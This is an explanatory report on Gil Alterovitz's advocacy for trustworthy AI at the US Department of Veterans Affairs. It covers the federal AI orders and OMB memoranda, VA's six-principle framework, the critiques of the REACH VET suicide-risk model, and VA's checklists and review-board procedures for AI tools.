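# Gil Alterovitz on trustworthy AI principles in federal health care

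## Alterovitz's role and the federal rules on AI from 2020

Gil Alterovitz is a researcher in biomedical informatics, the field that applies computing to medical and genetic data. In 2019 he took charge of artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. He then argued in papers, talks and congressional hearings that AI used on veterans must be trustworthy, meaning fair, transparent, accountable, private and safe. Meanwhile, two presidents and their budget office wrote rules on AI for the whole federal government. Those rules give such principles most of their legal force at VA.

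### From research director to chief AI officer

VA appointed Alterovitz as its first director of AI in July 2019. He was then a professor at Harvard Medical School and a member of the Computational Health Informatics Program at Boston Children's Hospital, according to Nextgov's *VA Appoints First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Director* (2019). ExecutiveGov's *Harvard Medical School Professor Gil Alterovitz Named VA's First AI Director* (2019) notes that he had already held a White House presidential innovation fellowship, which brings outside experts into agencies temporarily, and served on the Obama administration's Precision Medicine Task Force. A biography from Government Executive adds that he was a core author of the White House's 2019 plan for AI research.

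The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put Gil Alterovitz in its research office and, in November 2019, founded the National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) for AI research and policy, with him as director. VA announced the institute as a joint project of the research office and the secretary's Center for Strategic Partnerships that would take advice from veterans, other agencies, companies and universities. VA was already using AI to cut waiting times, identify veterans at high risk of suicide and help doctors interpret cancer tests. Alterovitz also ran "tech sprints", in which outside teams spent three months building tools on VA's open data. One tool matched veterans with clinical trials, as he recounted in GovCIO Media's *Patients, Providers Must Remain at Center of AI, Officials Say*. FedScoop's award profile *Dr. Gil Alterovitz* credits him with bringing more than 20 VA offices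 together to write the department's first AI strategy.

His titles changed, which matters because federal rules give specific powers to an agency's chief AI officer. Slides dated 20 July 2023 list Alterovitz (2023) as director of the NAII and chief AI officer of VA as a whole. By 15 February 2024, Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer, was also its chief AI officer. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) listed Worthington under both titles for a hearing that day, and Alterovitz only as the institute's director. In *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)*, slides dated 11 April 2024, Alterovitz (2024) gave his posts as NAII director and chief AI officer of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics. *From theory to practice*, a December 2024 journal article by Makridis, Mueller and colleagues, lists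 him as a co-author affiliated with VA and Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital. Journal affiliations often lag behind a move, so the April slides are better evidence of his role at VA.

By September 2024 the NAII had also moved to VHA's new Digital Health Office, where its job included putting AI products into daily operation, according to Worthington (2024), in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*. Its authority over the rest of the department stayed vague. In 2025 the NAII and the chief AI officer's team coordinated AI for health care "without a formalized governance relationship", according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

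VA's choices on AI matter beyond veterans because of the department's size. Alterovitz's 2023 slides list 9.1 million patients, more than 1,200 medical facilities and 120,000 clinicians, which makes VA the largest integrated health system in the country. Most American doctors and nurses do some of their training there, so they can take habits formed on VA's software to other employers. The department also has the data AI developers need most. It holds about 10 billion medical images, and some 800,000 people have given it genetic samples through the Million Veteran Program, a research project that links genes to medical records. Alterovitz called the program's genetic database the largest of its kind in the world. An error in a tool built on such data could affect many patients, and a leak would expose information that they cannot change.

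### Executive Order 13960

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, in December 2020. Its premise is that agencies will only be able to adopt AI if the public trusts how they use it. The text in the Federal Register (2020) sets nine principles for agencies that design, develop, buy or use AI:

1. Lawful: the AI respects the Constitution and the laws on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
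2. Purposeful: its benefits significantly outweigh its risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
3. Accurate: it works reliably, on the kind of task for which its developers trained it.
4. Safe and secure: it withstands weaknesses, manipulation and attack.
5. Understandable: experts, users and others can make sense of how it works and what it produces.
6. Traceable: people have clear responsibilities for it, and records document its design, inputs and outputs.
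7. Monitored: the agency tests it regularly and can switch it off.
8. Transparent: the agency informs Congress and the public about its use.
9. Accountable: the agency enforces safeguards, audits them and trains its staff.

Software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans, for example, meets the third principle only if it finds the spots and radiologists use it on chest scans. The order sets no numerical standards and prescribes no test, so it leaves open how often the software must find them. Several of the principles are also qualified. Agencies must make their AI understandable "as appropriate", and they must document and disclose only as far as is practicable.

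The order's firmer duties concern the AI inventory, a list of the specific ways an agency uses AI, called use cases. Each agency must compile the list every year, covering current and planned uses, and publish it within 120 days, leaving out classified and sensitive cases. While compiling it, officials must check existing AI against the order. They then have 120 days to produce a plan to make any system that falls short comply or to retire it, and a designated official must approve the plan. The order allows some leeway here too, since agencies need only "strive" to carry out the plans within a further 180 days, and only with the resources they already have.

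These duties cover AI that an agency buys or builds, whether new or old, including AI inside larger software. Defense and national security systems are exempt, but two other exemptions matter more for VA. The first is for AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation. That category was fairly clear in 2020, but it is unclear from the text whether it would include a chat assistant inside an office suite. The second is for research and development, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use. Much of VA's AI work began as research, as did Alterovitz's institute, so much of what he oversaw in the early years was outside the order's binding duties. Those projects depended on other safeguards, such as the committees that must approve research on human subjects.

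Veterans cannot sue VA for breaking the order, because its last clause rules out any enforceable right against the government. Pressure to comply has to come from the White House, Congress or auditors, and there was little of it in the first three years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed compliance across the government in December 2023. It found about 1,200 current and planned AI use cases, some of them recorded incompletely or inaccurately. Several agencies had no plan for updating their inventories and complying with the order, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget had not yet issued the guidance that agencies needed on buying and using AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

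### The rules of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed a much broader order on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described AI as holding both "promise and peril" and gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. It did not repeal the 2020 order.

The budget office followed on 28 March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, which filled much of the gap that the auditors had found. It set requirements that agencies had to meet before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and it treated "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI as separate categories. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace these ideas to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, companies and academics, which led first to the Biden White House's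 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. At VA, the immediate task of a new AI Governance Council, chaired by the deputy secretary, was to carry out the memorandum. Worthington noted in the department's compliance plan that the memorandum did not cover most AI research. Prospective studies with real-world effects had to satisfy both the research rules and the memorandum.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a revision of the budget office's memoranda. M-24-10 stayed in place until 3 April 2025, when the office's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded it. In its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements".

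The tone changed more than the substance. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the chief AI officers, governance boards and expanded inventories all remained. The two risk categories became one, "high-impact" AI, a change that JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as both a simplification and a narrowing. Friedler and Selbst likewise find that the two memoranda share an origin, despite the change of administration.

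### What M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on privacy, access to government services, and human health. A system is still high-impact if a person checks its output.

Vought also listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and two of the categories cover much of VA's work. One is health care, including diagnosis, treatment, patient risk assessment and the medical functions of devices. Another is decisions on applications for critical federal benefits and on continued eligibility for them. An official can rebut the presumption only in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of each determination.

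The memorandum sets seven minimum practices for AI in this category, two of which come before deployment. The agency must test the system in a way that reflects its expected real-world performance. If a vendor does not share the code and data, staff can still query the product and study its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

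The remaining five mostly apply once the system is in use. The agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in performance, train its operators, and keep human oversight suited to the risk, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision made with AI must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Users and the public must be able to give feedback.

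Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. This rule is stricter than the 2020 order, which asked agencies to make plans and strive to comply, but it has two exceptions. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, although staff must still apply the practices where they can. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Each waiver must be certified again every year, reported to the budget office and summarized publicly. Only the agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver, so at VA that power lies with the department-wide post that Worthington held by 2024, not the VHA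 post that Alterovitz held.

The memorandum exempts less research than was exempt in 2020. It does not cover basic or applied research unless the purpose is to develop a particular AI application for agency use. It would therefore cover a project to build an AI tool for VA's clinics.

### The duties on VA in late 2026

Executive Order 13960 has outlasted the broader order that followed it. In July 2025, GAO still listed it among the current sources of agencies' duties, and M-25-21 directs agencies to keep their AI trustworthy in accordance with it. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 also requires agencies to compile an AI inventory, so revoking the order would not end that duty. VA published its 2025 inventory in late January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*.

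In late 2026, VA must follow the nine principles, publish its AI inventory every year, and correct or retire AI that violates the principles. M-25-21 also requires it to keep a chief AI officer and a governance board, maintain a policy on generative AI (software that produces text or images), and apply the seven practices to every high-impact use that has no waiver or pilot exemption. In June 2026, the department's inspector general was evaluating VA against that memorandum. Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 no longer apply to VA.

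The seven practices' protection of patients depends on which tools VA classes as high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General found that VA had classed its Ambient AI Scribe, a tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact, which triggered human oversight and testing before deployment. VA had not classed two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, as high-impact, although staff were using them to draft clinical notes and summarize patients' care. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The inspector general recommended that VA evaluate the chat tools as high-impact AI and require safeguards, and the under secretary for health agreed.

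## Alterovitz's case that AI used on veterans must be trustworthy

Alterovitz made most of his case for trustworthy AI in 2021, in the months after Executive Order 13960. He explained the ethical basis for it in a June commentary with three colleagues. In his own talks that year, he also claimed that trustworthy AI is more than ethical AI, that it leads to adoption, and that even a transparent model can be biased.

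### Veterans and research ethics

In *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Makridis, Hurley and colleagues (2021) call for extra scrutiny of AI used on veterans. Veterans belong to what the federal government calls "potentially vulnerable patient populations". New technology can affect such groups more strongly than others, and they may find it harder to benefit from it. The authors assume that the government should use AI and ask how it should do so.

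Makridis and colleagues draw their ethical principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 federal statement of principles for research on human subjects. They take respect for persons to mean protecting people's autonomy and privacy, and beneficence to mean seeking the greatest net benefit while guarding against harm, including long-term harm. Justice means that people whose data researchers collect should benefit from the results. This duty is especially important for VA, which holds records on millions of people. The department cannot treat those records as a free resource for science or industry, since in their view research is only "a means toward delivering value to veterans".

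The authors consider three of the order's nine principles especially relevant to veterans' health, namely that AI should be purposeful, accurate and understandable. Their examples of purposeful AI include software that would suggest jobs based on a veteran's combat records and self-reported skills and preferences, and wearable devices that would monitor veterans who live far from a clinic. Both ideas need very sensitive data, and the authors warn that disrespect for privacy would undermine the confidence of people who have already sacrificed a great deal.

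Alterovitz and his coauthors do not make fairness one of their three principles. They treat bias as a risk to manage under purpose and as a sampling problem under accuracy, and they tell researchers to check that their data reflect veterans' ethnic and gender mix. They do not say what VA should do with a model that is accurate overall but performs poorly for a small group. Critics later said VA's suicide-risk model had this fault.

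### Trusted AI and AI that deserves trust

Alterovitz spoke at an online training session on AI ethics, which MeriTalk's *VA Official Charts Progress on AI Trustworthy Framework* dates to 12 August. He said that trustworthy AI is ethical, but "not all ethical AI is always trustworthy AI". GovCIO Media & Research's *VA’s Road to Trustworthy AI with Transparency, Standards* reports his explanation that trustworthy AI also removes potential biases and protects privacy. These are odd examples, because most people would already call a tool unethical if it were biased or leaked private data. His other requirement, that AI be technically reliable, supports the distinction better. A team could act ethically in building a cancer detector, with patients' consent and for a good purpose, and the detector might still miss tumors and so be unsafe to rely on.

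He then claimed that upholding these standards "allows for increased adoption of artificial intelligence", and called trustworthy AI a step toward that goal. The executive order has the same premise. The Department of Veterans Affairs also made trust part of its policy in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021), which lists raising veterans' trust in AI as one of four strategies, with its own performance indicators.

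The argument overlooks the difference between trust and trustworthiness. People adopt tools that they trust, but they can trust a tool that does not deserve it, or reject one that does. *Advocating for trust in and trustworthy AI to transform evidence synthesis*, a 2025 article on AI for reviewing research, treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as a perception that users grant. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review from the same year, concludes that the goal should be appropriate reliance, not as much trust as possible. An indicator that tracked only trust could therefore improve even if veterans were trusting bad software.

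Adoption can also come without much trust. VA introduced REACH VET at all its hospitals in 2017. The software identifies patients at high risk of suicide. Clinicians acknowledged 51 percent of their alerts in March 2017 and 99 percent by September 2021, according to slides by McCarthy, a VA official, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Either management pressure or trust could explain the rise. Patients did not choose to be scored, since the software scores everyone in VA care.

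The adoption claim is more convincing over the long run. People who trust a tool that has not earned it may stop trusting it when its failures come out, and they may come to distrust good tools too. Makridis and colleagues (2024) warn that irresponsible use of AI can raise barriers to beneficial tools in this way, though they do not measure the effect. Even if the effect is small, the Belmont duties give VA a reason to make its AI trustworthy, so Alterovitz's case does not depend on adoption.

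At an event on 13 May 2021, Alterovitz said VA needed people with the expertise to tell whether the AI "under the hood" was trustworthy, MeriTalk reported. These people would also have to buy AI, monitor it and audit it over time. VA was planning a pilot to certify them. In August he told FedScoop that VA had begun by training researchers and had soon moved on to clinicians such as pharmacists. In a VA statement that autumn, he promised training for leaders and end users too. Such training helps people judge AI on its merits, but only up to a point. The statisticians behind REACH VET had plenty of expertise, yet outsiders still had to draw attention to what the model left out.

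### Flawed data and missing veterans

In the August talk, GovCIO Media & Research reported, Alterovitz also warned that flawed training data can bias a model's results even if developers have programmed it correctly and disclosed everything about it. He therefore did not think transparency was enough. His warning is right because a model learns the patterns in its data, and publishing its code does not add patients missing from that data.

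Citing a Census Bureau survey, the 2021 commentary says the country has roughly 18 million veterans, of whom VA covers roughly 9 million. VA's data therefore miss about half of all veterans, and the commentary expresses particular concern about those who are homeless. The gap is wider if one counts only veterans who use VA's care. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, put them at 5.9 million of 18.8 million veterans in 2021, or 31 percent.

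VA patients also differ from other veterans. According to Harris and colleagues, 39 per 100,000 VA patients die by suicide each year, compared with 30 per 100,000 among all veterans. Using the VA patients' rate as an estimate for all veterans would overstate the risk by 30 percent, and adding more VA patients to the sample would not correct the error.

If VA trains a model on its patients and uses it only on similar patients, the absence of other veterans from the data does little harm to its accuracy. Their absence matters more when new patients differ from past ones, or when another health system uses the model. The missing veterans also get no benefit from it. Of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022, 49.6 percent had received neither health care nor benefits from VA, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). A model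 that uses VA's health records could not have flagged them.

### REACH VET and women's risk factors

REACH VET was in national use two years before Alterovitz arrived, so he was not responsible for its original design. It is still a good test of his views on bias because so much about it is public.

VA had strong reasons to build it. McCarthy notes that 72 percent of suicides were among patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts in answer to a screening question. VA's researchers turned to health records, and their first model used 381 variables, such as diagnoses, emergency visits and past suicide attempts. Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, helped cut these to 61 with penalized regression, a method that drops variables that add too little to the prediction. Each month the software estimates every patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days and flags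 the top 0.1 percent, about 6,300 people. A coordinator at the hospital then alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient.

Most suicides happen outside the flagged group. Harris and colleagues recomputed the original model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.28 million patients died by suicide, including only 3.4 of the 6,276 the model flagged. The model therefore missed 98.1 percent of the deaths, and about 0.05 percent of flagged patients died by suicide that month. Suicide is so rare that even if a perfect model had flagged as many people, no more than about 2.8 percent of them would have died by suicide that month. The model did better on a broader measure, as 5.2 percent of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within the month. VA's evaluation of the whole program found fewer documented attempts but no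 significant effect on deaths.

Critics accused the model of bias in 2024. In March, Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, warned that it used men as its baseline. In May, the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation in The Markup, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). Its reporters found that the model gave preference to divorced and widowed men but not to any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. The suicide rate among women veterans had risen 24 percent between 2020 and 2021, about four times the increase among men.

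VA defended the statistics. Matthew Miller, its head of suicide prevention, told the Fuller Project that developers had considered sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors. In Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), a spokesperson argued that the model prioritizes only those at highest risk, but conceded that being male raises the score. Men have a higher suicide rate than women. But women are only about 9 percent of VA's patients, so a variable that matters greatly for women and little for men adds little to the model's overall accuracy, and a method that selects variables for their overall contribution will tend to drop it. The definition of fairness that Alterovitz and his co-authors give in the 2024 paper, similar results for similar people, does not settle the dispute, because the two sides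 could disagree about whether a widow and a widower with the same medical record are similar.

Sexual trauma is a risk factor for men as well as women. One in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA clinician that they have experienced it, which comes to roughly 270,000 women and 160,000 men in VA care. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 5 million VA patients aged 50 or older that estimated how many would attempt suicide by age 90. Among men, the figure was 18.7 percent for those who had reported such trauma and 6.3 percent for the rest. Among women, it was 8.7 and 2.9 percent, so the risk was about three times as high in both sexes. This does not refute Miller, since a factor can predict attempts over many years and still add little to a 30-day forecast of deaths that already counts past attempts and diagnoses. But it makes the omission harder to defend in a program meant to find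 people who need help.

Alterovitz was right that a model can work as its designers intended and still produce lopsided results, but he was less right to blame flawed training data. Much of the problem came from the developers' choice of what to predict and which variables to keep. The data were incomplete because some victims do not report sexual trauma, but VA asks every veteran about it and had the answers on file.

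VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It adds sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on the records of more than 7 million veterans, that identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. The miss rate of 98.1 percent therefore applies to the old version. But the new model's developers used records from 2016 to 2019, before the sharp rise in women's suicides, so VA needs to check that the result still holds for women.

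### Understandable or merely reliable

Alterovitz wanted explainable AI from his first months at VA. In December 2019 he told a forum that VA was investing in AI whose results one could explain "to the patient, to the physician", GovCIO Media reported. In the August 2021 talk he called accountability very important but emphasized that AI should be understandable. He argued that people who can trace an insight back to its data can also be confident that the system is not releasing data it should keep private. According to the 2021 commentary, people can follow simple decision trees and linear regressions but struggle to interpret deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation.

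The legal scholars Claudia Haupt and Mason Marks are more permissive. As Makridis and colleagues summarize their view in the 2024 paper, AI recommendations need no transparent or causal interpretation as long as they are reliable. There is medical precedent for this, since doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Alterovitz and his co-authors reply that opaque advice may be accurate in the short run but not stay so "as the checks and balances on model evaluation weaken". Staff who have seen a tool do well may stop testing it, while patients, treatments and record-keeping change around it. If nobody knows why the tool worked, it is hard to tell which changes like these will make it fail. The tool itself may also change. *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 article on health care regulation, notes that algorithms that keep learning can drift without any deliberate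 change by the manufacturer.

One answer is for hospitals to regularly compare a tool's output with what happened to patients, which can reveal a decline even if no one understands the model. This works well for common conditions that doctors can soon confirm, but badly for rare ones. REACH VET's developers had found that the suicide rate in the top 0.1 percent was 30 times the overall rate. For 2018, Harris and colleagues found it to be 19 times the rate among everyone else. The drop may not be decay, because the flagged group had so few deaths that the margin of error runs from 12 to 31, and the earlier figure came from the 381-variable version. Reporters who read the list of variables could see "widowed and male" on it, a problem that would have been hard to find by counting deaths. This supports Alterovitz's case for understanding the model.

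Scholars disagree about whether accuracy alone is enough to justify using AI in clinical care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, contrasts the view that it is enough with the view that clinicians need explanations because they must justify their own judgments. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on negligence law, comes closer to Alterovitz. It argues that a legal duty on doctors to use AI cannot rest on statistical superiority alone, and would also require regulatory approval, institutional endorsement and transparency about how the tool works.

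VA's revised version of REACH VET has more than ten times as many predictors as the old one and combines several models, so a clinician or a reporter will find it harder to see why it flagged someone. VA accepted this in exchange for better predictions that, according to the developers, are also fair. Alterovitz and his co-authors ask for accuracy, fairness and understandability together, but they give no rule in their papers for trading one against another.

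## How VA's framework and local checks were meant to govern AI

Executive Order 13960 left agencies to work out how to test AI against its nine principles. VA condensed the nine into six principles of its own, the Trustworthy AI Framework. It also planned checks for AI tools in its hospitals, regional networks and headquarters. Several of these checks came from Alterovitz's institute.

### The 2021 strategy

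The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published its first AI strategy in July 2021. The strategy had four goals: to improve veterans' care and benefits with existing AI, build up VA's own research and staff, increase trust, and work more with other agencies and companies. In it, VA promised to apply the order's principles to "all existing and future AI use cases" and to keep checking tools for bias and declining performance once they were in use.

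The department also planned a "trustworthy AI certification" for tools trained on data representative of veterans, and it meant to track the share of tools that qualified. Representative data would not have been enough, since critics of REACH VET objected to its choice of variables. The department's next strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), came four years later and does not include the certification. Its nearest equivalent is a goal that all high-impact uses meet the federal risk standards.

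### From nine principles to six

VA adopted the Trustworthy AI Framework in July 2023. Denis McDonough, then secretary of veterans affairs, called it the foundation on which VA would design, buy and use AI, MeriTalk reported. In a 2024 paper in *Health Policy OPEN*, Makridis and colleagues explained how the framework was derived. Alterovitz helped conceive and supervise the work, while three of his colleagues did the analysis and wrote the draft.

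The authors compared the executive order with six other documents. Two came from agencies with their own AI or data programs: VA's Data Ethics Framework, a regulation on the use of veterans' data, and the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. The others were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, GAO's accountability framework, the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. For fairness, the authors also drew on Executive Orders 13985 and 14091, in which President Biden told agencies to advance racial equity.

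They then grouped principles with similar wording. This can show that the documents share a vocabulary, but two agencies that both require "reliable" AI may still disagree about whether a particular tool is reliable enough.

| VA's principle | Principles of the order behind it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | Purposeful | A clear benefit to veterans or the public, with minimal risk |
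| Effective and safe | Accurate; safe and secure | Accuracy and reliability throughout the tool's life, and active management of risks |
| Secure and private | Safe and secure; lawful (privacy) | Resistance to attack, and use of data only for the intended purpose |
| Fair and equitable | Lawful (civil rights) | Steps to find, reduce and monitor bias |
| Transparent and explainable | Understandable; transparent | Plain information on when AI is in use, how it works and what data it uses |
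| Accountable and monitored | Traceable; monitored; accountable | Named responsibility, regular testing and a human fallback where appropriate |

The authors merged some of the order's principles and split two others. They divided lawfulness between privacy and fairness, and "safe and secure" into safety and security. Fairness gained the most. The order covers it only through civil rights, and in 2021 Alterovitz and his co-authors did not include it among their three most relevant principles for veterans.

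Effectiveness and safety became one principle because mistakes by a diagnostic tool can harm patients, so an inaccurate tool cannot be safe. But an accurate model can still do harm, for instance if it sends so many alerts that nurses stop reading them. A reviewer who assesses both under one heading might accept good accuracy figures as proof of safety. The reasoning also suits hospitals better than benefits offices, where an error is more likely to harm a veteran's finances than their health.

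### What the principles require of a tool

Slides Alterovitz presented in July 2023 list AI research, operations and purchasing among the interests the framework was to serve, so it was not only for clinical tools. Makridis and colleagues work through one clinical example, a chatbot that answers patients' health questions before they talk to a clinician. The same principles can also apply to an administrative tool, such as the software VA uses to extract information from disability claim documents.

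To show that a tool is purposeful, its team should forecast its benefits and costs, compare them with those of an alternative that does not use AI, and choose metrics for checking the forecast later. For the chatbot, the authors ask whether its training fits the questions patients will have and whether people will use it outside its scope. For the claims software, the benefit might be days saved per claim, compared with what extra clerks or a simpler form could save.

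To show that the chatbot is effective and safe, the team should compare it with human support staff, learn how it commonly fails and decide what role a person will have in checking its answers. The claims team would need to know how often the software misreads a date or a diagnosis. Either system should hand over to a person, pause or shut down in unexpected conditions.

Security and privacy raise similar questions for both tools, since claims files also hold medical details. The team must know where the system stores what people enter, who can access the model and what sensitive data it was trained on. The authors suggest synthetic data and zero-knowledge proofs as safeguards. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data.

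To assess fairness, the authors want the chatbot's performance broken down by race, gender and socioeconomic status. This fits poorly with their definition of fairness as similar results for similar people, because a tool can meet that definition and still work worse for one group. The breakdown is the more useful test, since a hospital can do it without first deciding which patients count as similar. The authors also describe an algorithm that gave Black patients lower priority for care because its developers had trained it to predict costs instead of health needs. They conclude from this that developers must check their choice of variables as well as the quality of their data, which goes further than Alterovitz's 2021 warning about flawed training data.

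Transparency means telling patients that a chatbot took part and letting them reach a person if they do not understand or trust it. A veteran with a disability claim would also need to know that software had read the file. If nobody can explain a model's output, the authors think clear documentation of its limits may be an acceptable substitute. Accountability requires someone to track performance, train users and record how they use the tool.

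None of these requirements has a pass mark. Makridis and colleagues want AI to perform "at least above current standards of practice", but in a note they leave each specialty to decide whether AI must beat human performance or only match it.

### The revoked equity orders

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Orders 13985, 14091 and 14110 in a single order. The 2020 order's civil rights clause and VA's Data Ethics Framework still support the fairness principle. But VA no longer has presidential instructions to advance equity through AI or to consult its civil rights offices when it designs or buys a system. In September 2024, Worthington had reported that VA was exploring how to bring the framework into offices such as the Office of Health Equity and the Center for Women Veterans.

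The 2025 strategy does not mention bias, fairness or equity, and it does not name the Trustworthy AI Framework. In it, the Department of Veterans Affairs does promise to be "transparent, safe, secure, and understandable" in its use of AI, and says it will update its "AI management framework" to match current federal requirements. It is unclear whether that phrase refers to the six principles, and so whether VA has kept their 2023 wording.

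### A sepsis model and the "effective and safe" test

Makridis and colleagues illustrate the danger of weak testing with a model meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It performed reliably in a controlled setting but missed 67 percent of cases in a hospital. The model came from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, not from VA. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays, and the model raised an alert in 18 percent.

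In 1,000 such stays, 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would flag 180 patients in all, so about 157 of its alerts, or seven in eight, would be false.

A single accuracy figure would leave out much of this. The model would be right about 796 of the 1,000 stays, but a rule that never raised an alert would be right about 930 and catch no cases. The model was better than chance, since 180 random alerts would catch only about 13 cases. But the framework requires judging a model against current practice, and by that standard this one did badly because it added little to what clinicians were already doing. Of the 70 patients with sepsis, it would flag only about five whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time.

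These figures describe an old version. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model that year and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Other sepsis tools have done better. Makridis and colleagues credit one with cutting sepsis deaths by 20 percent. A hospital therefore has to test the particular tool it plans to use, on patients like its own.

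### The checklist and the research module

Before researchers at a VA hospital build their own AI model, such as one for sepsis, they can go through a planning checklist that Alterovitz described in FedScoop's *Agencies sharing AI use cases after December executive order*. The checklist builds on earlier work by the Food and Drug Administration and VA's ethics center, and covers the protection of research participants, the security of veterans' data and bias in training data. VA surveyed AI experts in government, universities and companies while developing it, according to MeriTalk reporter Perez.

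Alterovitz called the checklist "essentially an educational tool". It can help teams think of problems early, when they are easy to fix, but it is voluntary, so careless teams can ignore it.

In 2022 Alterovitz reported that a medical center with the checklist had chosen differently from one without it. This is weak evidence that the checklist works. Medical centers differ in their staff, patients and projects, any of which could explain the different choices, and a different choice is not necessarily better. A fairer test would give the same proposals to many reviewers, only some of whom had the checklist, and have independent experts judge the decisions.

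The next check is a set of extra questions for institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects. This check has come closest to having a published evaluation. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) argue that many IRBs are equipped to review AI research but lack members who understand AI. Alterovitz initiated the project, and his institute funded it.

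The sepsis team would have to describe how well its training data represent the patients the model is for, how it will limit bias and how it will measure effectiveness. It would also explain its privacy protections, whether it tells volunteers about the AI and what could happen to them if the model is wrong. On the form, the team would classify the model as informing human decisions, driving decisions under human oversight, or acting with no oversight. If the team plans to profit from veterans' data, it must say what veterans will get in return. This requirement applies the Belmont principle of justice, which Alterovitz and his co-authors had stressed in 2021.

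VA piloted the questions at four sites in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. The article describes one case in detail, a study of a blood test for lung cancer. The sponsor and the project both had "AI" in their names, but the protocol did not make clear whether the test used machine learning. The IRB assumed that it did and sent the sponsor the questions. Several rounds of correspondence revealed that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the project eventually closed.

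This shows that the module's questions can expose a vague proposal, which is useful. It does not prove that the module prevents risk, as the authors claim, because there was no dangerous AI tool to catch. Their claim that the module speeds up review is also doubtful, since they report no review times and their main example took several rounds of questions. The other evidence is praise from reviewers, including a neurologist in Kansas City, where the IRB had used the module on four of seven AI studies. He said reviewers had not looked at projects from an AI perspective before. That benefit is plausible, but the pilot had no comparison group to show whether the IRBs made better decisions.

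### Hospital, regional and central review

The module does not help if the hospital buys a sepsis model or introduces one as a quality improvement project, because neither route normally goes through an IRB. In his April 2024 slides, Alterovitz proposed AI oversight committees at medical centers to check purchases and quality projects against the executive order. He listed the committees among VA's "mechanisms in the field" but did not say how many hospitals had one.

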